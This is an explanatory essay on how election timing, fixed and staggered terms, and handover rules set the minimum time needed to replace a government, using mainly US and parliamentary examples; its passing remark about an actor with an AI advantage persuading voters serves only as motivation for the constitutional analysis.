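# How electoral calendars and terms of office limit how fast power changes hands in democracies

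## What decides when voters can replace those who govern?

Citizens of a democracy ordinarily choose and replace the people who govern them through elections. Voters who change their minds must wait until an election is due or someone with the authority to call one does so. A party may lead in every opinion poll and still hold no office for two years because no election is due before then. After the vote, officials have to count the ballots and settle complaints, and the winners have to take office.

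Constitutions and election laws largely determine how long these steps take. The minimum wait is the shortest lawful time from a given day until newly chosen people can hold a given office. It varies by country, office and day, since a voter who changes her mind the morning after an election must wait far longer than one who does so a week before. This is an old subject in constitutional law, but it has become pressing because an actor with an AI lead (access to AI systems more capable than those of rivals) might persuade voters much faster than parties have so far, and it is unclear how much the electoral calendar would delay such an actor.

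### Presidential and parliamentary government

In a presidential system, such as that of the United States or Brazil, voters choose the head of the executive separately from the legislature. The president has a fixed term, which means the law sets its end date and neither the office-holder nor the legislature can ordinarily shorten it. Ministers answer to the president, who stays in office even after repeatedly losing votes in the legislature. Legislators in these systems usually have fixed terms too.

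Parliamentary systems, which are common in Europe, combine the two choices. Citizens elect a parliament, and the parliament supports a government, usually headed by the leader of the majority party or coalition. Bulmer (2017), in *Dissolution of Parliament*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, explained that such governments have no fixed term of their own and hold office for as long as a majority in parliament backs them. Parliament can remove the government by a vote of no confidence. Either a new government then takes over without an election, or parliament is dissolved, which means it is formally ended before its term is up, and the voters decide. In Canada in 2011, three opposition parties together defeated Stephen Harper's government in such a vote. Harper chose an election over resignation, and his Conservatives won more seats and an overall majority, so an early election does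 not always change who governs.

A parliament's term is usually a maximum, which an early election can cut short. In the great majority of parliamentary democracies, that maximum is four or five years. Schleiter (2018), in *Fixed Term Parliaments*, a briefing for the Irish Citizens' Assembly, reported that 42 per cent of elections in post-war Europe were held before the term had run out. Where the rules make an early election easiest to call, parliaments elected for four or five years served 3.3 years on average. Where no single politician can call one at will, the average was 3.8 years out of a term that is typically four. Of the 39 parliamentary democracies compared, only Norway permits no early elections.

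Schleiter calls a term fixed only if political choice cannot constitutionally affect the date of the election. By that test, Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011, since repealed, did not create fixed terms, and neither did a Canadian act of 2007 that is often called a fixed-term law. Both left politicians lawful ways to bring about an early vote. France is a mixed case because it combines a directly elected president with a prime minister who needs parliament's support, so a newcomer there has to follow both the presidential and the parliamentary election calendars.

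### The four parts of the wait

The minimum wait to replace those who govern is the sum of four periods: the time until an election is due or someone calls one, the legally required campaign, the count and any dispute over it, and the rest of the handover.

Voters can wait several years for the next election, and even the date of a regular election may be somewhat flexible. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisory body, noted in its *Opinion on the Scope of the Power of the President* in Albania that many states' laws don't set an exact day. They instead name the authority that picks the date, the period in which it must pick, and the period in which the vote must take place.

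Once the election is under way, parties need time to choose candidates, candidates need time to file their papers and reach voters, and officials need time to check what they receive. The ACE Project's *Electoral Calendar* gives an example from Romania in 2000, where presidential candidates had to submit hundreds of thousands of supporters' names. Reporters saw the petitions lying unopened in a hallway, and the Central Election Bureau responded by moving the boxes to an office that the public could not see into. Officials in an established democracy know the routine and can manage with less time than those in a new one, so there is no single minimum. Deadlines are hardest on newcomers. A party that misses the nomination date cannot stand and must wait for the following election.

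Counting usually takes hours or days, but a dispute can take much longer. The dispute over the American presidential vote of November 2000 lasted 36 days. It did not delay the new president taking office, because the courts finished well before the inauguration, which the law had already set for 20 January, 74 days after the vote.

The handover period is the time between an election and the day the winners take office. Because this includes the count, the fourth part covers only the days after the result is final, to avoid counting any days twice. The law usually sets the handover date in a presidential system, while in a parliamentary system the new parliament has to meet and a majority has to form. If no party has a majority alone, coalition talks may take several weeks or even months, according to Bulmer, and they sometimes fail.

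Almost all constitutions set deadlines for the election after a dissolution and for the new parliament's first sitting, because no parliament supervises the government in between. Bulmer regards a gap of more than about three months as exceptional and perhaps dangerous. Apart from coalition talks, the steps that follow a dissolution therefore take little time compared with a term of four or five years.

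In a hypothetical country, parliament has 960 days left in its maximum term. The law sets the election for 40 days after the term ends or, if parliament is dissolved early, 40 days after the dissolution. Counting the votes and handling complaints takes 10 days, and the new parliament takes another 20 to meet and approve a government.

| Part of the wait | Parliament serves its full term | Prime minister dissolves parliament today |
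|---|---|---|
| Until the term ends or someone calls a vote | 960 days | 0 days |
| Campaign period | 40 days | 40 days |
| Count and disputes | 10 days | 10 days |
| Rest of the handover period | 20 days | 20 days |
| Total | 1,030 days | 70 days |

In this country, a new party with overwhelming support would wait two years and ten months for an election if parliament served its full term. If the prime minister called an election at once, the wait would be 70 days, the shortest the law allows. The party cannot force an early election because the decision belongs to the prime minister, who would probably lose. Schleiter notes that leaders who can choose the date freely tend to call elections when they expect to win.

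Changes to the rest of the timetable would help the party less. If the legislature halved the campaign period, the count and the remaining handover, it would save 35 days out of 1,030. Delays in these later stages matter more when the election comes early. If coalition talks stretched the last 20 days to 90, the shorter wait would double from 70 days to 140. If nominations close ten days after a dissolution, a party founded on the eleventh day misses the election and may wait about four years for the next one, since an early election normally starts a new full term.

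### Why elections come at intervals

Majority rule does not in itself require intervals between elections. Citizens could record their support in a standing register and switch sides on any day, and the government would fall as soon as its support dropped below half. No country governs itself that way, partly for practical reasons. Elections cost money, and a campaign that never stopped would drain candidates' funds and probably tire voters. The ACE Project lists both problems among the drawbacks of a long electoral calendar.

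Governments also need time to carry out policies that hurt people at first and benefit them later. Schleiter cites evidence that voters weigh a government's recent record more heavily than its older one, which already gives politicians a reason to favour measures with quick rewards. A government that could fall in any week would have hardly any reason to accept harm now for a benefit in three years. International practice falls within a fairly narrow range. One standard in the Carter Center's collection of election rules gives four or five years as the usual interval between general elections and seven years as the longest there should be between presidential elections.

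The timing of elections also has reasons of principle behind it. In *Election Time*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2004) identified periodicity, simultaneity and finality as three properties of elections that people tend to take for granted. In a book chapter of the same title, Thompson (2010) described an election as "a discontinuous phase in a continuous process" and tied each property to popular sovereignty, meaning the capacity of majorities to control the government.

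Periodicity concerns the intervals at which citizens vote. Its value is that a present majority can overcome what Thompson calls "the dead hand of past majorities". He concluded that in the United States, where state legislatures often draw the boundaries of electoral districts, somebody independent of the legislature should draw them. Legislators who draw their own districts can keep an old majority in power through the next election, so that the vote takes place on time but does not let the present majority replace it.

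Simultaneity concerns how close together in time citizens vote. If they vote at different times, the result may mix the preferences of several majorities instead of expressing the will of one. Thompson (2008), in the *Journal of Social Issues*, added an argument from equal respect. No citizen's choice is worth more than another's if nobody can know more about the outcome than they would if everyone voted at once, and people who turn out on the same day show that they are willing to take part on equal terms. He therefore opposed publishing exit polls while voting goes on, and had doubts about the spread of early and postal voting. Those doubts are open to dispute, because early voting helps people who cannot reach a polling station on the day. Whichever side is right, early voting leaves campaigns less time to persuade some voters, since a voter may post her ballot weeks before the polls close.

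Finality is the extent to which a result stands until the next election. It gives the winners a legitimate authority that they keep whatever the opinion polls show. It also makes mistakes more serious, since voters who feel deceived cannot take their votes back. Thompson used finality to justify regulating campaign practices, such as electioneering advertisements, more strictly than would be acceptable in the rest of political life.

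Periodicity and finality conflict. An election lets today's majority replace the government an earlier majority chose, but until then the earlier choice stands. Longer terms therefore favour the people who voted last time over those who have changed their minds since. Thompson allows that countries combine the two properties differently, and observes that Americans vote at more regular intervals than citizens of parliamentary systems. A parliamentary election result is less final in one respect, because the government it produced may fall at any time, with or without a new election.

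The political scientist Juan Linz criticised the rigidity of fixed presidential terms in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990). In *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998), he described democracy as government *pro tempore*, or government for a limited time, and treated that limit as part of what democracy is. The winners may govern but must face the voters again, and the losers can accept defeat because they will have another chance. The interval between elections also matters, because an election would not settle who governs if the losers could reopen the result the following week.

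Some of the wait to replace a government is deliberate, but some countries fix its length more firmly than others. The American constitution ends a president's term at noon on January 20, while a Danish prime minister can choose when to call an election. How quickly power can change hands depends on which parts of the wait the law allows people to shorten, who can shorten them, and by how much.

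## How long do fixed terms make voters wait?

Where terms are fixed, voters can work out how long it is until the next election. The wait they should expect after changing their minds is harder to work out, because they don't know in advance when that will happen. Simple arithmetic gives a general answer. The United States, where the president and members of Congress all have fixed terms, is an example with real dates.

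### Average and longest waits

Suppose a country votes every L months, and opinion turns against the government at a random moment between two votes, with every moment equally likely. The average wait until the next vote is then L/2 months, and the longest is L. The chance of a vote within the next m months is m/L, as long as m is no greater than L. The chance of a vote within six months is therefore 6/48, or 12.5 per cent, in a four-year cycle and 6/24, or 25 per cent, in a two-year cycle.

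| Time between elections | Average wait | Longest wait | Chance of a vote within 6 months | Chance of a vote within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 months | 24 months | 25% | 50% |
| 4 years | 24 months | 48 months | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 years | 30 months | 60 months | 10% | 20% |
| 7 years | 42 months | 84 months | 7.1% | 14.3% |

Opinion does not turn at random times. Many voters think about politics mainly when an election is near, so large swings may cluster shortly before the vote, and people who change their minds then have less time to wait. An actor who wants to persuade voters can also choose when to begin, and would probably wait until a campaign was under way. Even so, if the actor first becomes able to persuade people on a random day, the average time from that day to the next vote is still L/2, regardless of when it starts work.

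The handover period after an election adds to the wait. An American president takes office about two and a half months after the vote, so a new president can be in office within six months of a randomly chosen day only if the election falls within roughly the first three and a half months. The chance of that is about 7 per cent, compared with a 12.5 per cent chance that the election itself falls within six months. Members of the House of Representatives serve two years and take their seats about two months after the vote, so the handover lowers the chance from 25 per cent to about 17 per cent.

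### Deadlines before polling day

These figures apply only if the ballot already includes someone who stands for what voters now want. A newcomer must first register as a candidate by a filing deadline. In the United States, each state sets its own deadlines, and most candidates for Congress must also win a primary, an election in which voters choose a party's candidate.

For the November 2026 elections, Illinois required candidates in its party primaries to file by 3 November 2025, exactly a year before the general election, and held the primaries on 17 March 2026. Texas set its filing deadline for 8 December 2025 and its primaries for 3 March. These deadlines are early, and many other states set theirs in the spring of the election year. Juliana Stratton, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Illinois, will take office on 3 January 2027, fourteen months after the state's filing deadline.

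If elections are L apart and the filing deadline falls f before the vote, someone who decides to run just before the deadline waits f for the vote, while someone who decides just after it must wait for the next cycle, or L + f. The average wait is L/2 + f. On the Illinois dates, L is 24 months and f is 12 for a person seeking a House seat through a party primary, so the wait is between one and three years and averages two. The filing deadline reduces the chance that the vote comes within six months of deciding to run from 25 per cent to zero.

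Independent candidates skip the primaries and can often file later than party candidates, although they have to collect signatures and lack a party's loyal voters. An actor with no candidate of its own can support one who is already on the ballot, in which case f does not matter. Filing deadlines therefore delay a new movement much more than they delay someone who is content to help an existing party or back one of its nominees. Even a nominee, though, has to win over two groups of voters on two dates. In Texas, a newcomer to the Republican or Democratic party needed enough support among primary voters by early March, eight months before the general election.

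### The American calendar from December 2026

The United States holds federal elections on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November of every even-numbered year. On 4 December 2026, a month after Americans voted, the next general election was almost two years away.

| Event | Date | Days from 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winners of the November 2026 elections take their seats in Congress | 3 January 2027 | 30 |
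| Next federal general election | 7 November 2028 | 704 |
| Winners of that election take their seats in Congress | 3 January 2029 | 761 |
| Winner of the presidential election takes office | 20 January 2029 | 778 |

A wait of 704 days is close to the longest possible for the House, since the 2026 and 2028 elections are 735 days apart. For the presidency, it is slightly less than average, because the interval between presidential elections is twice as long and more than half of it has passed. Anyone who wants both the presidency and a majority in Congress has to wait for a presidential election. Americans elect a new House at every presidential election and once in between.

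Special elections to fill vacant seats may come sooner and could matter if a majority were very thin, but they can't replace the president. A new party has less time than the table suggests. If Illinois and Texas keep similar timetables for 2028, it will need candidates ready to file there around the end of 2027.

### The midterm elections of 2026

The US elections of 3 November 2026 were midterms, which fall halfway through a president's term. Voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate, but not the president. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026) reported that Democrats had taken both chambers from the Republicans, the party of President Donald Trump. Republicans had hardly expected to lose the Senate when the year began. The president's approval ratings had fallen below 40 per cent, and voters were frustrated with the cost of living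 and what they saw as public corruption.

Voters wait 61 days for the change in Congress and more than two years for any change of president. From January, Democrats will run the committees that investigate the administration. They can block the president's nominees for judgeships, and any new Cabinet member will need some Democratic votes to hold the post permanently. The president keeps his veto until 20 January 2029, and Congress can override it only with two-thirds of both chambers. The Associated Press (2026) put the Democrats at 54 or more of the Senate's 100 seats, with some races still undecided, which is far short of two-thirds. Trump said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost Congress. NPR concluded that the Democrats' plans to make life more affordable might serve mainly as campaign material for 2028.

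The same election shows that the wait also depends on when voters become angry. Vice President JD Vance blamed the defeat on the war with Iran, which had begun eight months before polling day and had pushed up petrol prices. His explanation may be too simple, since voters had other complaints. But if he is right, those voters waited eight months to punish the government in a congressional election. Had the war begun in December 2026, they would have waited 23 months, by which time the war might have been over and prices back to normal.

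### The Twentieth Amendment and the handover period

The handover used to be much longer. The original Constitution named no day for terms to begin. In 1788 the outgoing national government chose 4 March 1789 as the day the new one would start, and later presidents and Congresses kept to 4 March. According to Annenberg Classroom, a civics education site, the handover was long because the winners needed time to settle their affairs at home and travel to the capital.

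Congress faced a further delay because the Constitution set its yearly session to open on the first Monday in December. Members elected in November began their terms the following March but usually did not meet until December, 13 months after the election. The old Congress, meanwhile, met a month after the election and sat until March, with defeated members still voting. A session held after an election but before the new Congress takes over is called a lame-duck session. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) notes that the new Congress sometimes met as early as March, especially when a new president was taking office.

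In 1922, Senator George Norris of Nebraska proposed a constitutional amendment to shorten the handover after elections. According to *The Presidential Terms Amendment*, a Heritage Foundation essay by the law professor Brian Kalt, the Senate approved the proposal in February 1923 and passed similar versions four more times in the 1920s. House leaders opposed it, and it made no headway there until Democrats won the chamber in the 1930 midterms. Congress sent the amendment to the states in March 1932, and enough of them had ratified it by 23 January 1933. The process took almost ten years from the first Senate vote, even though the long handover had few public defenders. The change came too late for Franklin Roosevelt, who won the presidency in November 1932, in the middle of the Great Depression, and waited 116 days to take office while the outgoing government did very little.

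Under the Twentieth Amendment, congressional terms begin at noon on 3 January and the president's term begins at noon on 20 January. FindLaw's *Twentieth Amendment* puts the presidential handover at 73 to 79 days, depending on the election date, down from about four months. The amendment shortened the wait far more for Congress. If opinion turned at a random moment in the two-year cycle, voters under the old calendar would have waited an average of 12 months for the election and another 13 for the new House to meet. That total of 25 months is now about 14. For the presidency, the average total fell only from about 28 months to about 26 and a half, because most of that wait comes from the four-year term, which the amendment did not change.

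If no candidate wins a majority in the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president, the House chooses the president. The president's term begins after that of Congress so that the new House can make this choice. Under the old dates, the outgoing House would have made it, even if voters had just removed its majority. Congress now counts the electoral votes on 6 January, three days after the new members' terms begin. The amendment's text does not expressly prevent Congress from moving the count to a day before 3 January, although Kalt says its framers clearly wanted the new Congress to decide.

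A disputed election cannot extend the outgoing president's term either. No presidential dispute has yet lasted past the end of a term, but if one did, the old term would still end at noon on 20 January and the vice president-elect would act as president until there was a result. Congress can decide by law who acts if there is no vice president-elect, and a 1947 statute puts the Speaker of the House next.

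A new Congress can first meet a few days after 3 January, because the amendment lets Congress choose another date by law. Power Orlando (2026), a local news outlet, reported that nine of the past 15 Congresses had opened on a day other than 3 January, and that the latest opening since 1995 was on 7 January. In 2027, 3 January is a Sunday, but even if Congress opens later, the old members' terms end at noon that day, so the outgoing majority would gain no time.

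### What an outgoing Congress can still do

Norris wanted to stop defeated politicians from making laws, but the amendment did not forbid Congress to meet after an election. The Congressional Research Service counts 25 lame-duck sessions since the new dates took effect, including one after every election since 2000. From 2000 to 2024, Congress used these sessions to pass 49 regular government funding acts and 26 temporary ones.

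A majority that has just lost an election can still do a lot before it leaves. Hudiburg (2018), in *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress Following a Majority-Changing Election*, counted seven sessions between 1940 and 2016 in which the majority party was about to lose control of at least one chamber. After their defeat in 1994, Democrats took three days to pass a trade agreement that had stalled before the election, with votes from both parties. After losing the House in 2010, they used the remaining five weeks to let gay Americans serve openly in the military, rewrite food safety law and extend a set of income tax cuts. The Senate also approved a nuclear arms treaty with Russia and confirmed 19 federal judges.

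The Republicans who lost in November 2026 had a similar list. News From The States' *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (2026) reported that the session was scheduled to last five weeks. By 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), Congress still had to agree on funding for federal agencies beyond 11 December, and Republicans also hoped to pass a defence bill, a farm bill and measures to speed up approval of building projects. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Republicans needed some Democratic support.

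Nominees need only a simple majority in the Senate. About 195 civilian nominees, including one for comptroller general, and at least 22 judicial nominees were waiting for a vote. Federal judges serve for life, and the comptroller general, who leads the office that audits federal spending, serves a 15-year term, so voters cannot reverse those appointments in 2028.

Laws passed in December 2026 may also be hard to undo. Repealing one takes a new law, which the president can veto. Unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him, anything he signs in the last weeks of the old Congress is likely to stand until at least January 2029. A defeated majority can therefore use the two-month handover to pass laws that the new Congress probably can't repeal.

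### Linz's case against fixed presidential terms

Juan Linz thought this rigidity was dangerous. In *The Perils of Presidentialism*, he argued that presidential democracies are more likely to collapse than parliamentary ones, and several of his premises concern time. The political scientists Scott Mainwaring and Matthew Shugart published the best-known reply, *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, as a working paper in 1993 and in revised form as a journal article in 1997.

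Linz contrasted presidential systems with parliaments, which can replace a failing prime minister at any time. He wrote that the rigidity of a presidential term "makes adjustment to changing situations extremely difficult". Mainwaring and Shugart agreed that this could be a serious weakness. They suggested shorter terms, preferably four years instead of the longer terms common in Latin America. By the arithmetic above, shortening the term from six years to four would cut the average wait for a presidential election from three years to two. They also considered letting either the head of government or a majority of the legislature call early elections for both branches, as new rules in Israel then allowed, so that whoever dismissed the other side would also have to face the voters. They admitted that this would not be a strictly presidential system, since fixed terms are part of the definition.

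They were less impressed by the flexibility of parliaments. In Somalia and Thailand, parliamentary democracy had failed partly because no cabinet could keep its support for long. In Britain, by contrast, a vote of no confidence is very unlikely to succeed when one disciplined party has a majority, and in the system they described, early elections mainly helped the ruling party to win up to five more years. A voter who wanted to remove a British government with a solid majority might wait as long as an American who wanted to remove a president.

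Linz also argued that because the presidency goes to one person for a fixed period, the losing side must wait at least four or five years for any share of executive power, which makes each election a more desperate contest. Mainwaring and Shugart replied that a party without the presidency may still win the legislature and block much of what the president wants. The Democrats lost the presidency in 2024 and won both chambers two years later. This fits the reply well but does not fully answer Linz, because they gained no executive power. In their working paper, Mainwaring and Shugart also counted legislative elections that come more often than presidential ones as a particular problem for presidential systems. Midterms let voters check the president sooner, but if the president's opponents win, the two sides may be stuck with each other until the next presidential election.

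Fixed terms can also end too soon. Many constitutions bar even popular presidents from running again, and Linz thought this made them rush into badly planned policies. Mainwaring and Shugart pointed out that a presidential system does not need such a ban, and favoured allowing re-election wherever institutions are strong enough to stop a president from rigging the vote. This might stop presidents from rushing, but those who ran again would have all the advantages of office, so voters who wanted a change might be less likely to get one at the next election.

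The last step in Linz's argument is that delay can lead to collapse. The president and the legislature can each claim to speak for the people, and if they deadlock, no early election can settle the dispute, so someone may turn to a coup. At first sight, the record suggests that presidential democracies are more fragile. Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* covers every democracy that existed between 1946 and 2002 and finds an expected life of 58 years for parliamentary democracies and 24 for presidential ones, which means a yearly risk of collapse of about 1.7 per cent and 4.2 per cent respectively.

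Cheibub nevertheless rejected Linz's explanation. If fixed terms caused deadlock and deadlock caused collapse, presidents without a majority should struggle to pass laws, and democracies with such presidents should fail more often. The data supported neither prediction. Presidents without a majority were about as successful at passing their legislation as majority coalitions were, and parties in presidential systems had ways to keep their members in line without the threat of an early election. Cheibub attributed the difference to history, because democracies that follow a military dictatorship are less stable than those that follow a civilian one, and presidential systems are more common in countries that have had military rule.

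His results weaken the claim that fixed presidential terms bring democracies down, although he compared whole systems of government and did not isolate the effect of term length. Linz and his critics hardly differ on how long voters must wait. A newcomer who wants the presidency has to wait for the current term to end, but once elected is protected by a fixed term too. Someone who held a majority for only a few weeks in the autumn of 2028 could win the US presidency and, unless Congress removed them, keep it until 20 January 2033.

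## How do staggered elections change the wait?

Staggered elections fill only some of a body's seats at a time. A party cannot gain the rest, called holdover seats, in that election even if it wins every race on the ballot. For example, only 34 of the 100 US Senate seats are due for election in November 2028. A party that started with no senators and won all 34, along with the presidency and every House seat, would still face a Senate made up mostly of other parties' members. How much staggering lengthens the wait depends mostly on how many seats the party already has.

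### The three classes of the US Senate

U.S. senators serve six-year terms. The constitutional text in Annenberg Classroom's *Article I, Section 3* divides them into three classes, so that one class is up for election every two years. According to the U.S. Senate's website, the first senators split into three groups in May 1789 and drew lots for terms of two, four and six years. No group contained both senators from the same state. Classes I and II now have 33 seats each, and Class III has 34. Ballotpedia's *Classes of United States Senators* lists the current terms as ending in 2027 for Class II, 2029 for Class III and 2031 for Class I.

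Suppose a new party has no senators and then wins every race. Its total depends slightly on which class comes up first.

| First election it wins | Seats after one election | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (Class III) | 34 | 67 | 100 |
| 2030 (Class I) | 33 | 66 | 100 |
| 2032 (Class II) | 33 | 67 | 100 |

A Senate majority is 51 seats, or 50 if the vice president, who breaks ties, is on the party's side. No class is that large, so the party needs two elections no matter when it starts. If it starts just before an election, it can win its second 24 months later and take those seats two months after that, for a total wait of 26 months. If it starts just after an election, it waits 24 months for its first win, another 24 for its second and two more to take its seats, for a total of 50 months. A party founded on 4 December 2026 would get its majority on 3 January 2031, after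 1,491 days. A filing deadline six months before polling day would add six months to both the shortest and longest waits.

No party wins every Senate race. To gain a majority in two elections, a new party would need to win 51 of the 67 seats that usually come up, or 76 per cent. Democrats had an unusually good year in 2026 and won 22 of 35 Senate races, or 63 per cent. At that rate, a new party would have about 42 seats after two elections and would need a third election, so it would gain a majority between 50 and 74 months after it started.

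Some Senate decisions need more than a majority. After the House has impeached a president, the Senate can convict only with two-thirds of the members present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. A party that won every seat in two consecutive elections would have 67 senators if one of those elections was for Class III. If it first won in 2030, it would have only 66 after the 2032 election and might have to wait until the 2034 election for the last vote. It could avoid that wait if it persuaded one other senator or if one opponent stayed away, since 66 is exactly two-thirds of 99. Any 34 senators can block a conviction, the override of a veto or the approval of a treaty, so a new party that won every Class III seat could block all three after one election.

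Vacancies can add a few seats to the regular class. Forte notes in *Senatorial Classes and Vacancies Clause* that governors must call elections to fill them. Florida and Ohio held such elections in November 2026 for the last two years of the terms that Marco Rubio and JD Vance had left unfinished. These two races, added to the regular ones, brought the number of seats at stake to 35, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate elections, 2026*. Sitting senators can also change parties without an election.

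### How much holdover seats help

A party with no seats could not have achieved the 2026 result. Democrats went into the election with 47 seats, counting two independents who sit with them, against 53 for the Republicans. 270toWin's *Partisan Composition of 2026 Senate Elections* shows that 13 of the Democratic seats and 22 of the Republican ones were up for election. Democrats therefore had 34 seats that were not being contested and needed to win only 17 of the 35 races for a majority.

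The Democrats won 22 races. In the days after the vote, the National Law Review (2026) listed seven gains, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Gains in Mississippi and Alaska followed. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports a final division of 56 to 44 and calls the nine gains the Democrats' biggest in a midterm since 1958. If a new party had won the same 22 races, it would have been the third-largest group in the chamber, behind 44 Republicans and 34 Democrats.

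Alaska's race was the last to be settled. The Associated Press called it for the Democrat on 17 November, two weeks after polling day (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The state certified the result on 23 November. Candidates then had until 28 November to request a recount and until 3 December to contest the result in court (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). The slow count did not lengthen the wait, because new senators would not take their seats until January.

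Holdover seats protected the Republicans too. In the new Senate, 31 of their 44 members hold seats that were not on the ballot. Just over 20 months before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Hold an Early Edge to Keep Senate Majority in 2026* (2025) reported that Democrats would struggle to win the chamber even if most voters turned against the president, because so few of the seats up for election were competitive. That expectation proved wrong, but it was reasonable given past results. KSL notes that the president's party held steady or gained Senate seats in seven of the 16 midterms before 2026, while it has gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War. Staggered elections are probably part of the reason for this difference, although whole states also vote differently from House districts.

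An established party can win a majority at a single election if it has enough holdover seats. It needs at least 18 when 33 seats are up for election and 17 when 34 are. Its wait, including the handover, is then between two and 26 months, two years less than a new party's. A movement that wants power quickly would therefore do better to take over an existing party than to found one.

It would do this through the party's primaries. In 2026 two sitting Republican senators lost theirs to rivals President Trump had endorsed. International Business Times' *Midterm Election Results by State* reported that Julia Letlow beat Senator Bill Cassidy for the nomination in Louisiana and went on to win the seat. In Texas, according to BolNews' *Democrats win control of US Senate, flipping chamber from GOP* (2026), Ken Paxton beat Senator John Cornyn and then lost the general election by a double-digit margin.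 Controlling a nomination does not guarantee the seat, but a nomination can help an outsider win one. Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026) reported that Annie Andrews, a paediatrician who had never held elected office, won in South Carolina as the Democratic nominee. She will join a majority in January, which she could not have done as the first senator of a new party.

However, a faction that won every Democratic primary in 2026 could not have replaced any of the 34 Democratic senators who were not up that year. Of their seats, 15 come up in 2028 and 19 in 2030. These senators might vote with the faction out of party loyalty or fear of a primary challenge, but they might also refuse. If they cooperate, capture gives the faction a majority after one election. Otherwise, the faction has to fill 51 seats with its own people, which takes as many elections as it would take a new party.

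### Slower complete change, faster partial change

Senators serve six-year terms, so it is fairer to compare the staggered Senate with one whose 100 seats all come up together every six years. Comparing it with the House, where every seat comes up every two years, makes staggering look like pure delay. In the table below, a party starts with no seats on a random day and wins every race, and the winners take office two months after each election.

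| What the party wants | All seats every six years | A third of seats every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Its first seats | 2 to 74 months, average 38 | 2 to 26 months, average 14 |
| A majority | 2 to 74 months, average 38 | 26 to 50 months, average 38 |
| Every seat | 2 to 74 months, average 38 | 50 to 74 months, average 62 |

The average wait for a majority is the same under both systems, but staggering narrows the spread. When all seats come up together every six years, a party could control the chamber within a few months or wait six years, depending on when it started. Staggering rules out both extremes. The chance of a majority within 12 months is about 14 per cent if all seats come up together and zero if they come up in thirds. With staggering, voters get their first new senators two years earlier on average but wait two years longer to replace the last of the old ones.

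Minnesota's 67 state senators normally serve four-year terms that all end together, so the state can hold a legislative election without a regular Senate election, as it did in 2018. Michael (2019), a retired analyst for the state's House of Representatives, explained in *How the Minnesota Senate Lost Its Stagger* that only one Senate seat was on the ballot that year, because of a chance vacancy in a Republican-leaning district. Democrats took 19 Republican seats in the state House and won it by 75 to 59, while Republicans kept the Senate by 34 to 33. The Democratic governor, Tim Walz, complained that the senators blocking his proposals had not faced the voters, and the next regular Senate election was not until 2020.

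Minnesota's 1857 constitution staggered state senators' terms but did not make clear what should happen after the legislature redrew the electoral districts. In 1883, in response to a question from the Senate, Attorney General William Hahn declared that every senator elected the year before had a full four-year term, which gave half of them two extra years. The state's supreme court agreed with him in 1948. Restoring the stagger would take a constitutional amendment, which the senators themselves would have to approve, and none of the many proposals has passed either chamber. Of the 38 states with four-year senate terms, 27 stagger them.

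Under the original rule, 16 Republican senators would have been up for election in 2018. Michael estimated that if Democrats had won a quarter of those seats, the same share of Republican seats they won in the House, they would have gained four and taken the chamber. The estimate is less certain when it relies only on House results from the same districts.

The effect of staggering is easier to estimate for the 2010 election, because every Senate seat was on the ballot. Republicans took 16 seats from the Democrats and turned a 46 to 21 deficit into a 37 to 30 majority. Under staggered terms, only nine of those 16 seats would have been up for election, so Democrats would have kept control by 37 to 30. Michael concluded that staggering helps the minority party when the chamber is closely divided, because that party needs only a few seats and will rarely miss a favourable election. When the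 majority is large, staggering helps it keep control after a bad election. A new party is in the weakest position because it starts with the largest deficit.

These re-runs assume that parties and voters would have behaved the same way under different rules, which is doubtful. The underlying pattern does not depend on the re-runs. Michael found eight elections between 1952 and 2018 in which a party gained at least an eighth of the seats in the Minnesota House. The Senate was on the ballot in four of those eight.

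### Madison's case for delay

The usual explanation for the US Senate's design is that the framers of the Constitution wanted to protect it from sudden changes in public opinion. James Madison made the best-known argument for this in *Federalist* 62 and 63, two essays of 1788 that urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. In *Federalist* 62 he warned that large assemblies give way to sudden passions and follow factious leaders, and that citizens struggle to know or rely on laws that change with every election. In *Federalist* 63 he added that voters may at times be "misled by the artful misrepresentations of interested men" and demand measures they will later regret. A Senate that did not change with every shift of opinion could resist those demands until voters had reconsidered.

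Madison assumed that misled voters would recognize their mistake if they had enough time. But the delay itself does not correct them, and if the misrepresentations continue through two elections, the new majority still takes power. A majority with good reasons to change the government also has to wait just as long as a deceived one.

He had wanted the Senate to change even more slowly. *Seven Year Senate Terms*, a short official history, records that he first supported seven-year terms at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and then nine-year terms, with a third of the seats renewed every three years. By the arithmetic above, a new party would have needed 38 to 74 months to win a majority under the nine-year plan. On 26 June the delegates settled on six-year terms, with a third ending every two years. Alexander Hamilton wanted senators to serve for life.

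Under the original design, state legislatures chose senators until the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters in 1913. Schiller and Stewart (2013) describe the earlier method in *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment* as a means of shielding the Senate from public influence. A new party at that time had to win state legislatures before it could win any Senate seats.

Historians have generally treated staggering as one more part of this protection. Wirls (2015), in *Staggered Terms for the US Senate*, argued that they were wrong about the framers' intentions. People in revolutionary America valued "rotation", the regular turnover of office-holders, as a guard against entrenched power. Wirls concluded from the convention debates and the arguments over ratification that staggering was a concession to delegates who feared a Senate with long terms, because it would expose the chamber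 to voters more often than long terms alone would. The convention record fits this reading. In Teaching American History's *Tuesday June 26 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, George Read of Delaware recommends a nine-year term partly because it would allow "a very convenient rotation", though he would have preferred senators to serve during good behaviour, which in practice meant for life.

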